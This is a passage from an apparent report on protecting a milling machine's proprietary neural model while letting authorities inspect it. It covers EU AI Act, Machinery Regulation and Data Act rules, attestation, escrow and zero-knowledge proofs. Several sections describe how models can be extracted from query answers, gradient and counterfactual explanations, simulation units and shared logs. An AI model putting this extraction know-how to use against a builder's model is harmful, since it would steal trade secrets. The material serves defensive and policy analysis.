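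With the weights, an inspector can prove how the model behaves across a whole range of inputs. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 + 3x_2 - 12)$ stays off whenever both inputs are between 0 and 2, because the sum is at most 4 + 6 − 12 = −2. Similar calculations for all 64 units give limits on the three scores, and may prove that the machine never chooses full feed while vibration is above a certain level, which no number of queries can prove. The second premise therefore holds for rare and dangerous failures, but not for ordinary performance.

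Contrary to the third premise, an inspector can use the weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any calculation on a model but cannot copy its weights. According to their comparison of audit techniques, this allows everything full white-box access does except copying. The builder could let the inspector's program calculate the limits above and report only whether the guarantee holds.

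The fourth premise is true of anyone who takes the file home, but the model's size also matters. A 90-megabyte image model is too large to copy into a notebook and carry out of a room, whereas the 1,539 numbers of the tool-wear model would fill only a few pages. The builder can limit what leaves the room, for example to a report of 200 pass-or-fail results. Such a report carries at most 200 bits, less than 2% of the roughly 11,200 bits that determine the tool-wear model.

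Queries can also leak the model, but every customer can make them, so giving an inspector black-box access adds little risk. Giving an inspector the training data adds more, because the recorded cuts normally never leave the builder and no buyer could extract them from the machine.

### What the AI Act lets inspectors see

Whether a builder can refuse depends on the law. In the EU, the AI Act sets the general rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as their task requires. They get the source code only upon a reasoned request, and only if two conditions are both met:

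- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements.
- They have exhausted the tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

For a machine builder, this order is backwards. The code that runs a small network is a few lines of multiplication and addition that any engineer could write, but a rival would pay a great deal for the recorded cuts.

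*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission, market authorities, certification bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, apart from exceptions in trade-secret law such as whistleblowing. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure what they receive and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

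In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argues that this favours companies. The Act does not define "strictly necessary" and has no procedure for settling disputes, so a company can delay an inspection just by claiming confidentiality. Gauci proposes secure facilities where experts examine algorithms, panels of specialists bound to secrecy, and a 30-day deadline for companies to justify confidentiality claims.

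The criticism of delay is reasonable, but Article 78 protects companies less than Gauci suggests. It restricts what authorities may request and what they may do with it, but gives the company no express right to withhold something an authority needs. Gauci also cites *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or a court, rather than the credit-scoring company itself, must weigh the company's trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation. That case concerned data protection, so it supports a machinery inspector only by analogy.

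For now, an authority can hardly need source code to check compliance with the high-risk duties, because they do not yet apply. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What changed for machinery

The same amendment exempted machines from most of the AI Act by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply. Three articles on supervised testing will also apply once the product law contains matching requirements. Articles 74 and 78 do not apply, so neither the two conditions for source code nor the Act's confidentiality rule covers the milling machine.

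The Commission must fill the gap by adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that, in principle, manufacturers do not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change concerning, because AI is increasingly taking over from mechanical safeguards in machines, and its failure can kill people. Both the lighter burden on manufacturers and the danger depend on rules the Commission has not yet written. The list of articles those rules must reflect includes none on inspectors' access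 to models.

The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, a date that a correction moved back by six days, as IBF Solutions reports. Its text, also on EUR-Lex, sets these duties for safety software:

- The technical documentation must cover the source code or programming logic of safety-related software. The manufacturer keeps the documentation for at least ten years and makes the code or logic available to a national authority upon a reasoned request, if the authority needs it to check compliance.
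- Where sensor data control safety-related operations, the documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data, and how the manufacturer developed and tested it.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, display this information at any time, and record any intervention in that software.
- A log of interventions and of safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload.
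- Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.

This is stricter for the builder on source code than the AI Act was, because the authority must show that it needs the code but does not have to exhaust other tests first. It is more lenient on training data, because the authority gets a description instead of full access.

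The one-year log could itself make the model easier to copy. If the tool-wear model fell under this duty and the machine logged every decision with its 20 readings, the log would collect 72 million labelled examples a year in the customer's hall, ample data for training a copy. The regulation requires these records only for proving conformity to an authority, so the builder can encrypt them with a key that the customer does not have. However, the EU Data Act may give the customer a claim to some of the same data.

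Machine-learning components with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to certify products. The body examines the documentation and a sample machine, and may ask for more samples. A camera that stops a press when it detects a hand performs a safety function. The tool-wear model mainly protects tools and workpieces, and its weights stay fixed after delivery, so the builder could argue that it is neither a safety component nor self-evolving. That argument is much stronger if a steel enclosure and a conventional cut-off protect the operator whatever the model outputs. A builder can keep its most valuable model away from inspectors by giving it no safety function.

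### Does "source code" include the weights?

Neither law settles this, and the wording of the AI Act supports either reading. Article 74 mentions only source code. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, which covers approval by notified bodies, grants access to "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, after all other reasonable means have failed. This suggests that lawmakers would have mentioned weights in Article 74 if they had meant to include them. On this reading, a notified body could examine the tool-wear model's 1,539 parameters, but a market authority could see only the program that uses them.

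The opposing argument is that authorities get source code to find out why a system behaves as it does, and a neural network's program reveals almost nothing about that without its weights. The same program could run a safe tool-wear model or a dangerous one.

The Machinery Regulation's phrase "programming logic" fits weights better. In ordinary software, the number 8 in the rule "stop if vibration exceeds 8" is part of the logic. Weights do the same job in a network, so an authority could reasonably demand them. A builder could reply that the weights came from training rather than programming.

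The dispute may matter less than it seems, because the EU's general market-surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, gives authorities other powers. They can demand access to embedded software when they need it to assess a product, which plausibly includes a model stored in the machine. They can also buy a machine under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. Few authorities are likely to have the equipment and time to do so, but a builder that refuses a lawful request cannot rely on the model staying secret.

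### Explanations that give the model away

Some people who never see a machine's weights still need to know why it did something. Where relevant, the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to show operators what they are going to do and why. The form of an explanation determines how much it helps someone trying to extract the model.

One common form is the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each input. For the linear wear model $y = 3F + 0.5T + 12$, it is

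$$\nabla y = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial F},\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial T}\right) = (3,\; 0.5)$$

The explanation reveals the model's weights, so one explanation and its accompanying answer are enough to copy the whole model, whether it has two inputs or 20. Without explanations, an extractor needs 21 answers to copy a model with 20 inputs.

A neural network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so each gradient reveals the exact slopes of one linear region. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes work by Milli and colleagues on networks with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *h* units. Under certain assumptions, recovering such a network from gradients takes a number of queries proportional to $h \log h$, while recovering it from labels takes at least a number proportional to $dh$. These expressions come to 266 and 1,280 for the tool-wear model,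 and to about 620 and 100,000 for a network with 784 inputs and 128 units. They leave out constant factors, so they are not query counts, but gradients clearly help most when a model has many inputs. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a surrogate needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision, such as "the machine would have kept full feed at a temperature 4 degrees lower". This gives the extractor a point on the decision boundary, which otherwise takes about a dozen queries to find. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that if these explanations always describe the smallest possible change, an extractor can efficiently copy decision trees and models that combine many trees.

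Rankings, which only list the readings that mattered most, seem to reveal much less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, on six datasets and five types of classifier. They took a published attack that uses the ranking to decide which inputs to change next, and replaced the ranking with a random choice. Across the 30 combinations, the surrogates' fidelity was on average 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random choices, and 0.64 points lower with LIME's. Both differences were well within the margin of error.

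LIME also reports the range in which each reading lies, for example a temperature between 38 and 44 degrees. Using the endpoints of these ranges as new test values raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. However, by default LIME sets these endpoints at the quartiles of background data, so they do not come from the model. Extractors who calculated quartiles from their own data did just as well, sometimes with only one example per class. They did 5.4 points worse when their data lacked more than half of the classes.

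Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. It reached an average fidelity of 80.1%, while the published attack reached 76.3% with full explanations and 69.6% when the service withheld the ranges. Withholding the ranges therefore protects only against attacks that have not been adapted to work without them. The results are encouraging for a builder but not conclusive, because the tests covered simple classifiers that return probabilities, not neural networks.

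A milling machine can display "feed reduced, mainly because of vibration" to its operator with little apparent risk of exposing the model. A certification body may need the model's gradients to find weaknesses, but the builder can provide them under supervision and keep them off the operator's display.

### Inspection rooms and escrow

In a supervised inspection room, the builder keeps the model on a computer without a network connection, and the inspector brings test programs. The builder's staff can check that a program does not print the weights, and both sides agree beforehand on what may leave the room. This gives the certification body the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. The room also suits inspection of training data, because a program can count how many of the recorded cuts in titanium were made with a badly worn tool without releasing any recording.

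Inspecting a model in a supervised room does not prove that the machines in the field run the same model. A dishonest builder could show the inspector a careful model and ship a different one. To guard against this, the inspector can calculate a hash of the inspected file and later compare it with hashes of the files on the machines. Too much supervision is also a problem. If the builder must approve every test, it learns what the inspector suspects and can veto tests it doesn't like. Having an independent party run the room would solve this, but it would also give one more party access to the model.

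Escrow can keep a model available for inspection years later. The builder deposits the model with a third party, which releases it only after an event named in a contract, such as a serious accident, a court order or the builder's bankruptcy. This helps because a machine may run for decades, while the Machinery Regulation's duty to keep documents can end after ten years, and a bankrupt builder may have no one left to answer questions.

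To keep the escrow agent from reading the model, the builder can encrypt it and split the key into two random shares, one for the agent and one for a safety authority. The agent and the authority then have to act together to open the deposit.

The weak point of escrow is the deposit, because an investigator who opens it may find a version the builder has since updated or a file that does not run. The agent should therefore test each deposit when it arrives, which requires either brief access to the model or a supervised test at the builder's premises. A deposit provides no evidence that the model is safe until someone opens it.

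### Attestation

Attestation connects the inspected model with the one in the machine. The certification body approves a model and records its hash. When an authority later visits a factory, the process is as follows:

1. The authority sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. Protected hardware in the machine, such as a TEE, calculates the hash of the loaded model and control program.
3. It signs the hash together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
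4. The authority checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old, valid reply. The authority learns nothing useful about the weights. The check takes seconds and would also help the builder meet the Machinery Regulation's duty to identify installed safety software.

Attestation conflicts with the serial numbers that a builder may hide in the last bits of 11 weights to trace a leak. Those bits change the hash, so 2,000 machines would have 2,000 different hashes. The builder could submit all the hashes, or set these bits to zero before hashing. With the second method, machines with slightly different weights share one approved hash, and the certification body has to confirm that the differences cannot change a decision in a way that matters for safety.

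An attestation is only as reliable as the chip's signing key. The researchers who tapped the memory of server processors forged attestations, and a customer with a milling machine has years to try something similar. Even a genuine attestation shows only that the approved model was loaded, not that a sensor was working or that the certification body was right to approve the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

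A zero-knowledge proof makes the same connection by mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The builder proves that a hidden model, fixed in advance, gives a certain output for a certain input, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. For weights *W*, input *x* and output *y*, the claim is

$$\text{there is a } W \text{ such that}\quad \text{Commit}(W, r) = c \quad\text{and}\quad f_W(x) = y$$

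Here *c* is a public commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The random number *r* keeps anyone from guessing the contents, and the builder cannot exchange them afterwards. The proof then takes five steps:

1. The builder publishes *c* when the certification body approves the model.
2. Software translates the model into equations over whole numbers. Multiplication and addition translate directly. Replacing negative sums with zero does not, so the builder proves that each pair of numbers before and after this step appears in a fixed table.
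3. The builder runs the model on *x* and records every intermediate number.
4. The software encodes these records as polynomials in such a way that two of them are identical only if every equation holds. The inspector, or a hash function in the inspector's place, picks a random point, and the builder proves that the two agree there.
5. The inspector checks the short proof against *c*, *x* and *y*.

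One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree 1,000 have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. If the inspector chooses among $2^{61}$ points, a false claim passes with a probability of at most one in 2.3 quadrillion.

Proofs for large models have to be divided into parts. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits large tables of weights into smaller ones, proves each separately and merges the proofs into one. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, and many processors can work on the proofs at once. It publishes a hash of the numbers that pass between layers so that each layer's proof starts where the previous one ended. Each layer adds about 7 kilobytes to the total proof size.

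Producing proofs still takes a lot of time and memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that proving takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model. *ZKTorch* (2025) was the first system to handle every model in a standard set for edge devices, including the image network ResNet-50, but it ran on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

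The same paper proposes a far faster method that takes milliseconds. The builder commits to all the intermediate numbers, and the inspector asks to see a few chosen at random. This relies on the assumption that a model that gives different answers also has measurably different intermediate numbers. The method does not suit a secret model, because the proof must include the weights along the checked path. If each check exposed one hidden unit of the tool-wear model, it would take about 300 random checks on average to reveal all 64.

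No zero-knowledge system could run on the milling machine's controller fast enough to prove all ten decisions it makes each second, but the builder can produce the proofs later from the machine's log. Suppose someone has installed a different model that chooses another setting in 2% of cases. If an investigator picks 300 logged decisions at random and asks the builder to prove what the approved model would have chosen in each case, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one proof will contradict the log. This check works only if nobody has altered the log.

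The proof also cannot hide what the answers themselves reveal, so an inspector who demands thousands of proofs is collecting a training set.

### From which model ran to whether it is safe

All the proofs so far concern individual answers, so a dangerous model passes as long as it is the one the builder committed to. *Certified but Private* (2026) offers a guarantee about the hidden network itself. The builder calculates limits on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs, as an inspector with access to the weights would, and proves in zero knowledge that the calculation is correct.

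One such proof took 45 seconds for a network that recognises handwritten digits and has three layers of 20 units. The table look-ups accounted for 43.6 seconds, and proving the multiplications for only 0.35 seconds. The tool-wear model has about as many hidden units, so proving a few hundred guarantees might take several hours, which is acceptable because each version is approved only once.

Proofs of this kind let an inspector check a guarantee without access to the weights, but an engineer still has to judge what could go wrong and choose which guarantees to prove. For example, a proof that the model never selects full feed when vibration exceeds 8 is useful only if 8 is the right limit and the vibration sensor is in the right place.

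| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection room | The inspected model passes the inspector's tests | That the machines run this model |
| Escrow | Someone can examine the model later | That the deposit is current, and anything about safety |
| Attestation | The machine has loaded the approved model | That the chip's key is still secret, and that the approval was right |
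| Proof of one answer | The committed model gives this answer to this input | That the input was genuine, and how the model behaves on others |
| Proof of a guarantee | The hidden model keeps within stated limits for a range of inputs | That these are the right limits, and that the machines run this model |

For the tool-wear model, an inspection room and attestation would give a certification body and a market authority most of what they need, at far lower cost than cryptographic proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the builder and the inspector have no third party they both trust. For instance, a customer that also makes competing machines might demand proof of a safety guarantee from a supplier that would never let the customer's engineers into the inspection room.

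## Secrecy and working with other systems

Other equipment in a factory has to work with a proprietary AI model every day. A milling machine that uses one works alongside robots, conveyors and planning software from other manufacturers, and the customer expects to keep connecting and repairing the machine for decades. Other companies usually need to know something about the model to connect or repair the machine.

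### Three levels of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to work together. At the first level, the model itself runs on another maker's hardware. If the workshop wanted to move the tool-wear model to a different brand of controller, the builder would have to deliver the model in sealed form or give the new supplier its layers, its weights and the scaling of the 20 readings, which together make up the whole secret.

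At the second level, the model stays where it is and exchanges messages with other software. For example, a planning program might request the setting the machine has chosen. Machine builders often use OPC UA, a communication standard that gives each value a name and a data type so that other programs can read it. The messages contain no weights, but every extra value helps an extractor. If the machine also published the probabilities behind its choice as whole percentages, an answer could take 5,151 forms instead of three and would carry about 12.3 bits instead of 1.6. The theoretical minimum number of answers needed to copy the model would fall from 7,000 to about 900.

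At the third level, companies exchange the data that the model uses and produces. The tool-wear model makes 72 million decisions a year, each with 20 readings of four bytes, so a year's readings take up about 5.8 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Someone with these readings and the chosen settings has what they need to train a surrogate, even though the readings contain no weights either.

### Four forms of delivery

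ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which Facebook and Microsoft launched in 2017, is a widely used open file format for moving neural networks between systems. An ONNX file lists a network's operations in order and normally stores the weights with them. Free viewers display both, and the format has no built-in encryption.

An open model file can still behave differently on different controllers because their chips round numbers differently. If the model scores full and reduced feed almost equally for a cut, one controller may run at full feed and another at reduced feed. Safety tests on the old controller therefore do not automatically cover the new one.

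A compiled engine is less portable than the original network. For example, an engine built with Nvidia's TensorRT runs by default only on one GPU model and with the software version that built it. This is a problem for the customer once Nvidia stops making that GPU, because building an engine for its successor normally requires the original network.

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for exchanging simulation models, maintained by the non-profit Modelica Association. A car maker can use it to combine suppliers' models of a robot, a conveyor and a milling machine and test a production line before installation. Each supplier delivers a functional mock-up unit, an archive that usually contains compiled code and a text file listing the inputs and outputs. The simulation program sets the inputs, advances the unit by a time step, such as a tenth of a second, and reads the outputs.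 The supplier can leave out the source code and choose which variables to list.

Such a unit hides the weights from ordinary users, but the model can be much easier to extract from it than from the machine. If a laptop ran the unit 100,000 times a second, 300,000 queries would take three seconds instead of more than eight hours. The unit can also accept 64-bit numbers, so the coarse converters behind the machine's sensor sockets no longer limit the precision of the inputs. Two optional functions make extraction easier still. One saves and restores the unit's internal state, so the extractor doesn't have to replay long stretches of past input. The other returns derivatives of the outputs, the same gradients that make some explanations revealing.

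The builder can avoid most of this by leaving the real model out of the unit. Someone planning a production line mainly needs to know how long each cut takes, and a crude model with the right average times is enough. Anyone who needs to test how the machine reacts to a badly worn tool can do so on a real machine.

The fourth form is a remote service, where the model stays on the builder's server.

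| Form of delivery | Who can run it | Who can inspect it | Who can repair or adapt it | Who can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ONNX file | Anyone with the file and suitable software | Anyone with the file | The customer or another supplier | Anyone with the file, exactly |
| Compiled engine | Anyone with the file and the matching chip | Someone with a decompiler | Usually only the builder | Anyone with the file, for the same type of chip |
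| Sealed simulation unit | Anyone with FMI software and a supported computer | Users see the listed variables, others must decompile the code | Usually only the builder | Anyone with the file, or an extractor at high speed |
| Remote service | Account holders, while the service lasts | Account holders see only answers | Only the builder | An extractor, or someone who breaks into the server |

Encryption and hardware binding can restrict copying of the first three forms, but they also restrict who can run and repair the model.

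### Describing a model without disclosing it

Another supplier often needs only a description of the model. The Asset Administration Shell, a standard that grew out of Germany's Industrie 4.0 programme, is a digital record of an industrial asset. It consists of submodels, each covering one subject, such as the nameplate or technical data. The Industrial Digital Twin Association publishes templates for these submodels, including one for simulation models that covers their purpose and the software they need.

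A builder could describe the tool-wear model in the same way. The record would list the 20 inputs with their units and permitted ranges, the three possible settings, the rate of ten decisions a second, the alloys the builder tested and a hash that identifies the version. Anyone connecting planning software to the machine would need little else. The permitted ranges would save someone extracting the model some trial and error, but the owner of a machine can find most of them by experiment.

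The description also helps competitors in a legitimate way. A supplier with its own wear measurements could build a different model that takes the same readings and returns the same three settings. If the controller accepts other companies' software, the customer could switch to that model without replacing the machine. However, the description is only the builder's claim and does not prove that the model works on the listed alloys.

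### A controller fails after ten years

Binding a model to one chip's PUF blocks legitimate repairs as well as counterfeiting. If the milling machine's controller breaks down ten years after the sale, the workshop may have a backup of the disk and find an identical controller, but the model will not work there because the new chip has a different PUF.

To get the machine running again, a technician registers the new chip with the builder. The builder encrypts an archived copy of the model for that chip and sends it back. Encryption takes less than a second, but the builder must still have the right version of the model, the matching control program and the software that encrypts them. If the manufacturer no longer makes that controller, the builder also has to adapt the program to a newer one and test it again.

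The builder must also decide whether the request is honest. A customer could report a failure that never happened and end up with two working controllers. Asking for the old controller back prevents this, unless the customer says a fire destroyed it. If 2% of the builder's 2,000 machines need a new controller each year, its staff will handle 40 requests a year, or 800 over 20 years.

For the workshop, the main cost is waiting. If the machine earns 100 euros an hour for eight hours a day, a repair over the internet that takes an hour costs 100 euros in lost work, and a three-day wait for a technician costs 2,400. The builder can reduce this cost in several ways:

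- It can sell a second controller, already bound, for the customer to keep as a spare. This covers only the first failure, and the customer then holds two working copies of the model.
- It can bind the model to a dongle, which the technician moves to the new controller. The customer can do this without help, but the machine then depends on a small part that someone can lose or steal.
- It can let the machine run without the model at a fixed, cautious feed. If that makes the machine 30% less productive, the workshop loses 240 euros a day instead of 800.

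The cautious feed is the best minimum for any bound machine, because it needs no contact with the builder and reveals nothing about the model. It must be safe for worn tools, and the builder can test this before delivery.

### When the builder no longer exists

A machine that never gets its model back loses the workshop 240 euros a day, or 60,000 euros a year. This could happen if the builder becomes insolvent. The workshop's legal position would then be weak. In Germany, an insolvency administrator can generally choose whether to continue a contract that neither side has fully performed. American bankruptcy law lets licensees keep their rights to intellectual property, including trade secrets, if the trustee rejects the licence, but it does not require anyone to provide new encrypted copies. The administrator may also sell the model to the highest bidder, who may have no interest in old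 machines.

Escrow can cover both this risk and later inspections, but the deposit has to contain more than the model because secure boot rejects any program without the builder's signature. If the builder deposited its private signing key, anyone who obtained the key could install software on all 2,000 machines. It is safer for the builder to sign a version without hardware binding and deposit it, encrypted, with every release.

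Releasing the unbound version to every customer would in effect end the secret, and the creditors might object to losing a valuable asset. Alternatively, the escrow agent can keep the model and encrypt it for one replacement controller at a time, using a program the builder has already signed. A fee of 50 euros per machine, charged at sale, would raise 100,000 euros, or 125 euros for each of the 800 replacements expected over 20 years. That might pay for a routine re-encryption but not for adapting the program to a new controller.

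A court may refuse to enforce a release clause that depends only on the builder's insolvency. A clause that applies when the builder has not answered a repair request for ten working days is easier to defend, and it also covers a solvent builder that has lost interest in the product.

### What the Data Act gives customers

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives a business customer a right to the machine's data, but no general EU law gives the customer the keys to a bound model. The Act covers connected products, which collect data about their use or surroundings and can pass it on, even if only through a cable. The right belongs to the product's user, which can be a company that owns, rents or leases it.

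Article 4 requires the data holder, usually the manufacturer, to give the user the data it can readily obtain, free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, in real time. Article 5 lets the user have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent repair company. Manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees are mostly exempt. The weights fall outside these duties because they come from the builder's training, not the customer's use of the machine.

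An offline milling machine is a special case, because the builder holds no data from it. Article 3 addresses this by requiring machines placed on the market after 12 September 2026 to be designed so that the user can access their data directly, where this is relevant and technically feasible. A builder that encrypts a safety log for the authorities therefore cannot assume that it may also withhold the ordinary sensor readings from the user.

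Whether a model's outputs count as shareable data is less clear. Recital 15 of the Data Act includes raw and pre-processed data, such as a temperature or a speed, but excludes information that proprietary, complex algorithms infer from that data. A forecast that a bearing will last another 40 days probably falls outside the Act, as do the probabilities behind a choice of feed.

The chosen setting is harder to classify. It comes from a proprietary model, which is a reason to exclude it. However, the feed rate also describes how the machine physically ran, and a position sensor on the axis measures it. A customer with the axis data can see whether the machine ran at full feed, slowed down or stopped. The exclusion therefore protects a displayed forecast much better than it protects a controller's decisions.

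### From shared data to a surrogate

A single workshop can already train a surrogate on its own log, but that log records few badly worn tools. Article 5 could remove this limit. If 50 workshops each make 100,000 cuts a year and ask for their data to go to the same maintenance company, the company receives five million examples a year, including 10,000 stops, compared with 200 from a single workshop. The data also cover far more alloys and conditions than any one customer's, and the company gets them without ever touching one of the builder's machines.

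The Data Act forbids users and third parties from using the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one the data came from. A rival therefore may not put the surrogate into its own milling machines. The Act deliberately allows competing services, so the maintenance company could probably use what it learned to offer tool-change advice. A replacement controller is a less clear case, since it is a product but does not compete with a whole milling machine.

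A builder cannot simply close these gaps by contract. Under Article 7, a term that limits the user's rights under this part of the Act does not bind the user, so a blanket ban on training with logged data might be unenforceable. The builder has a stronger position if it identifies the trade secret at stake and agrees on specific safeguards with the customer.

### When a builder may refuse

Under the Data Act, manufacturers must share even trade secrets if the recipient keeps them confidential. They can withhold them if the recipient will not agree to the necessary safeguards or breaks them. As a last resort, a manufacturer can refuse a particular request if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite the safeguards. Article 4(8) covers such refusals for requests from users, and Article 5(11) covers them for third parties. The manufacturer must give its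 reasons in writing and notify the national authority, which in Germany is the Federal Network Agency, according to *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

The builder of the milling machine would struggle to meet this test. A surrogate trained on one workshop's log might be poor, so handing over that log is unlikely to cause serious damage. The damage comes from combining 50 logs, but the builder has to justify each refusal separately. A joint business statement published by spcr.cz (2026), the website of the Czech industry confederation, opposes this case-by-case proof of harm and calls on lawmakers to exclude trade secrets from the Act altogether.

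In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second ground for refusal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A manufacturer could also refuse if there were a high risk of the secret reaching companies in countries with weaker protection, or EU companies controlled by them. This would help against a workshop owned by a rival in such a country, but not against a request from a workshop and a maintenance company that are both independent and based in the EU.

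### Siemens' case for an exemption

Siemens' position paper *The Data Act* (22 June 2026) goes much further. Siemens makes controllers and other industrial equipment, so it receives such requests. It wants lawmakers to exclude business customers from the data-sharing rules and to exempt any data that are a trade secret or from which someone could derive one.

Siemens argues that businesses already arrange data access by contract and do not face the imbalance that consumers do. It says that a disclosed secret is lost for good and that manufacturers can hardly meet the conditions for refusing disclosure. It also expects the rules to discourage investment, since companies have less reason to pay for sensors and AI development if competitors can obtain the resulting data.

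Another complaint is that the Act requires a manufacturer to have a contract with each customer before it can train a model on non-personal data from that customer's machines. Siemens warns that customers who refuse will leave gaps in the training data, while competitors outside the EU can use such data freely. The European Law Institute, an independent legal research organisation, shares part of this concern. In *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True*, Wendehorst and colleagues (2026) explain that a probable drafting error might let a Chinese car maker keep using data that European manufacturers had to stop using in September 2025 unless their customers agreed.

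Siemens' request to exempt data that could reveal a secret is the weakest part of its case. Any log that pairs a model's inputs with its decisions can help train a surrogate, so the exemption would cover most of the useful data from any machine that contains a model. A builder would have to share less data as it handed more functions to models.

Siemens also calls Article 5 unnecessary between businesses because customers can obtain their data under Article 4 and pass it on. This argument holds only if lawmakers reject Siemens's main request, which would remove those customers' rights under Article 4.

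### The case for access

Companies that use machines have good reasons to want the rules kept. They need their machines' data, though not a copy of the builder's model. A car maker that orders 200 machines can insist on data access in the contract, but a workshop with 12 employees usually has to accept the standard terms. The workshop's position is even weaker after the purchase, because only the builder can supply the machine's data. If it runs machines from five manufacturers, it also needs all their data in one maintenance program, and negotiating with all five may cost more than the program saves.

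In *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, warns that refusals could become the default unless the law sets strict thresholds and provides for independent review. It also points out that many provisions are still taking effect, so there is little evidence that they have failed. EDRi is mainly concerned with personal data and public oversight, but independent review would also matter to the workshop, because the workshop cannot judge whether a log it has never seen would reveal a secret.

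The ELI wants to keep the duty to share but make the right to refuse clearer and stronger. Wendehorst and colleagues find the current test ambiguous because it could concern either safeguards that are too weak or customers who might not follow them. They favour the second reading and propose letting a manufacturer refuse when serious damage is highly likely "if the user fails to apply" the agreed measures.

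This wording may give manufacturers more room to refuse than the ELI intends. The builder would have to show that a breach would be harmful, but not that this workshop is likely to commit one. Almost any valuable secret would meet that test, though the proposal still limits refusals to "exceptional circumstances". Requiring both a likely breach and serious damage would fit that limit better.

### Where the amendment stands

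The Commission's proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The governments disagreed about trade secrets from the start. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France among those that wanted stronger protection. Czechia replied in written comments to the Council that the wider exemptions in the June draft undermined the Data Act's main principles, and said the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece also preferred the previous text.

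Even the effect of the Commission's proposal was disputed. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), dated 1 June, says the Commission had not changed the refusal rule in substance. Three weeks later, the draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the EU, 2026) described the foreign-disclosure rule as an additional ground for refusal. Under this draft, according to Simmons & Simmons, the Commission would also have to issue guidance on how manufacturers can demonstrate serious damage. Austria objected that guidance would not give companies enough legal certainty, as APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026) reports.

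The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists weak protection of trade secrets among the German government's main criticisms.

Parliament has not yet decided, and its draft reports from June take a different approach. Simmons & Simmons report that the legal affairs committee's draft would delete the new ground for refusal. The internal market committee's draft would allow refusal only where there is a specific risk that safeguards cannot control, and would require a fast official review of every refusal. The two lead committees' joint draft does not address trade secrets. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it still has to negotiate with the Council. Until a new law takes effect,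 a builder that wants to withhold a log has to meet the existing test.
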